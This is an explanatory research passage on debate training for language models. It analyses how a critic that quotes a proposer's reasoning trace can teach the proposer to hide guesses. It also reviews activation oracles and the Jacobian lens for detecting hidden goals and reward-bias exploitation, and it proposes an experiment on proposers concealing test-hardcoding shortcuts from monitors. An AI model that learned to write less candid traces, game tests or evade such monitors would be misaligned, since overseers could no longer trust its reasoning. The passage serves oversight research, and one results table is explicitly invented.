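A judge in debate training is a grader, and a critic who quotes the trace shows it to the judge. To see why this matters, write $z$ for the chain of thought and $a$ for the answer. The policy-gradient update uses the probability of producing both:

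$$\log \pi_\theta(z,a\mid q)=\log \pi_\theta(z\mid q)+\log \pi_\theta(a\mid q,z).$$

The reward changes both terms, so training always affects the reasoning. But if the judge sees only the answer, two traces that lead to the same answer earn the same reward on average, so training doesn't directly favor the one that looks better. Once the critic can quote the trace, the reward also depends on how the proposer worded the trace.

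Suppose a proposer gives the same wrong answer twice, and only the first reasoning trace includes a statement that the answer is a guess. If the reasoning is private, the judge accepts each answer with probability 0.6, and the update treats the two traces alike. If the critic can quote the statement, the probability that the judge accepts the first answer falls to 0.2. The mean is then 0.4, so the first trace scores 0.2 below it and the second 0.2 above it, which trains the proposer to make the same guess without admitting it.

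The model would also learn to avoid guessing if it had a better answer. Which lesson has the stronger effect depends on how often the model finds the right answer, and it may rarely do so on hard problems.

A developer could let the critic read the trace but not quote it, so that the critic had to show the flaw in the public solution. This would weaken, but not eliminate, the proposer's incentive to write a less candid trace, because a candid one would still help the critic find the flaw and so lose the proposer reward.

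Training the two roles separately would better protect the reasoning trace. In some debates, the critic could read the proposer's reasoning, and only the critic would learn from the verdict. In the rest, the reasoning would stay private and the proposer would learn as usual. The critic would practice inspection, and the proposer would never lose reward for candid reasoning. However, the proposer would never be trained against a critic that could read its reasoning, and sharing weights between the two roles could weaken the separation.

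### How one model learns to read another's activations

If developers can't rely on written reasoning, a critic could inspect activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a second copy of the model to answer questions about them:

1. Run the first model on a text and record its activations at one layer, with one vector (list of numbers) for each chosen token.
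2. Write a question for the second copy, the oracle, with a placeholder for each recorded vector.
3. While the oracle processes the question, add each vector to its own activations at the matching placeholder.
4. Compare the oracle's reply with the known answer, and adjust its weights to make the right reply more likely.

In step 3, the recorded vector $v$ may be much longer or shorter than the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, so they rescale it to the same length:

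$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions that the first model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded stretch. Examples of the third kind need no labels, so developers can make as many as they like.

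Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten GPU hours, which is little compute compared with training debaters. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without being trained on those versions. This would be useful in debate, where the debaters' weights keep changing. But Karvonen and colleagues tested only narrow changes to a model, and a long run of debate training might alter its activations more.

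Their hardest tests used models with something to hide:

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A coded instruction that the model follows but doesn't reveal | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| A fact about a fictional person, from activations on the person's name (open models) | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained oracle |
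| The same kind of fact (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 35% | no clear gain from training on more tasks |

Methods that used only the models' text remained competitive. The oracle matched or beat the best of them on two of three secret-keeping tasks, but did worse at finding out which gender a model assumed its user to be. The best text-only method had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is...". So a critic might learn as much from giving a copy of its opponent a cleverly phrased prompt as from reading the opponent's activations.

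The oracles often guessed wrong, and they usually gave an answer even when their confidence was low. A judge should give little weight to an accusation based only on a tool that is right 21% of the time. The tool could still give a critic useful leads. In the payment example, a reading that pointed to lost connections would be worth following even if four in five such readings were wrong, because a correct one could help the critic find the faulty code and show it to the judge.

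A more serious problem for debate is what researchers call text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the text that the first model was reading and answer from that text. Suppose Bob asks an oracle whether Alice believes her own solution. If the oracle works out from her activations what the solution says, finds a mistake and replies "no", Bob still doesn't know what Alice believed. He has only the oracle's assessment of the solution, which he could have got by giving the oracle the solution itself.

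The test with fictional people guards against this, because the text contains only a name and the fact exists only in the model's weights. Accuracy on this test was low, but Karvonen and colleagues caution that the models' knowledge of these facts was fragile, because they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and finds faults in two of the standard training tasks. It proposes using better conversational data, text that the first model wrote itself, and activations from several layers at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels, though nobody has found one yet.

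### Words a model is ready to say

A second kind of tool doesn't need a trained interpreter. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

They start with an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and calculate how a small change to it would alter the model's final layer, at the same position and every later one. A matrix called the Jacobian records these effects. They average it over a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one context, and call the result $J_\ell$. The model's own output matrix $W_U$ then converts the activation into scores for every token in its vocabulary:

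$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", though neither appeared in the prompt or the reply. In other examples, the lens showed that a model had noticed a bug in some code, or had recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another, which tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". A proposer that had learned to flatter its judge might show similar signs.

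Software can compute these lists directly, so a judge could use it to repeat a critic's reading exactly, whereas an oracle's reply is a second model's interpretation. But a list of words doesn't show what Alice thought about them. If "bug" appears while she is writing a program, she may only have thought about how to avoid one, so Bob would still have to test the program.

The lens also misses most of a model's processing. It covers only single-token concepts, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers blocked the representations it captures, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its ability to do more complex reasoning (Anthropic, 2026). The lens might therefore help expose a deception that the proposer plans step by step, but be less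 useful for exposing a false fact that the proposer recalls automatically.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, even when nobody interrupted, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens and the model behaved better. Removing the new representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case the words reflected a real change in the model.

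Cross-examination also interrupts the debater, and debate training would reward whatever answer satisfied the judge. This might make debaters more honest in the same way, or it might teach them to have reassuring words ready, which would make the lens less useful to a critic. The experiment doesn't show which would happen in a debate.

### An experiment to settle the question

The basic test is to run the same debates with and without access, on problems that have an answer key and that the judge can't easily solve. Two extra conditions would help to explain any gain:

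| What the critic gets besides the solution | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows how well ordinary debate does |
| The proposer's chain of thought | Shows the total effect of reading the opponent's reasoning |
| A chain of thought from another attempt at the same problem | Shows whether any extra working helps as much |
| Readings of the proposer's activations | Shows the total effect of activation tools |
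| Replies to the same questions from a model that reads only the solution | Shows how much the activations add to the text |

The judge should have, and must use, software that checks quotations against the trace, repeats readings and measures how much a disputed step mattered. The researchers should first make sure the critic and judge meet the conditions under which Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps. Otherwise, a null result might be due to a careless judge rather than useless evidence.

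The first stage needs no training. If ordinary debate gives 80% accurate verdicts, it would take about 900 independent debates in each condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. Running every condition on the same solutions would reduce that number.

The second stage would train debaters in three ways: without access to the opponent's internals, with access while both the proposer and the critic train, and with access only while the critic trains. The run without access is essential because reinforcement learning alone may change the traces. The researchers would compare the proposers' accuracy across the three runs and check whether their traces stayed informative.

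For that check, they could include programming tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as writing the expected test results into the program instead of computing them. Software can detect when a proposer does this. A monitor whose findings never affect the reward then reads the trace to see whether the proposer admitted it. The table gives invented results for two training runs:

| | Before training | After: proposer hides shortcuts | After: proposer gives up shortcuts |
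|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that use a shortcut | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Traces that admit it, among those solutions | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Solutions with an incriminating trace | 24% | 6% | 4% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would think both runs had gone well. The first two rows show that one proposer learned to cheat less, while the other only learned to write less about its cheating.

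Researchers could run some of the tests with the datasets and code that OpenAI has released from its monitorability evaluations, and compare the results with those from models that never took part in a debate. The equivalent check for activations would use a tool that the critics had no access to during training.

If traces became less candid in the run with full access than in the one without it, developers could still try training only the critic. If traces became less candid there too, it would be safer to keep the reasoning private during training and let critics read it only when testing the finished model.
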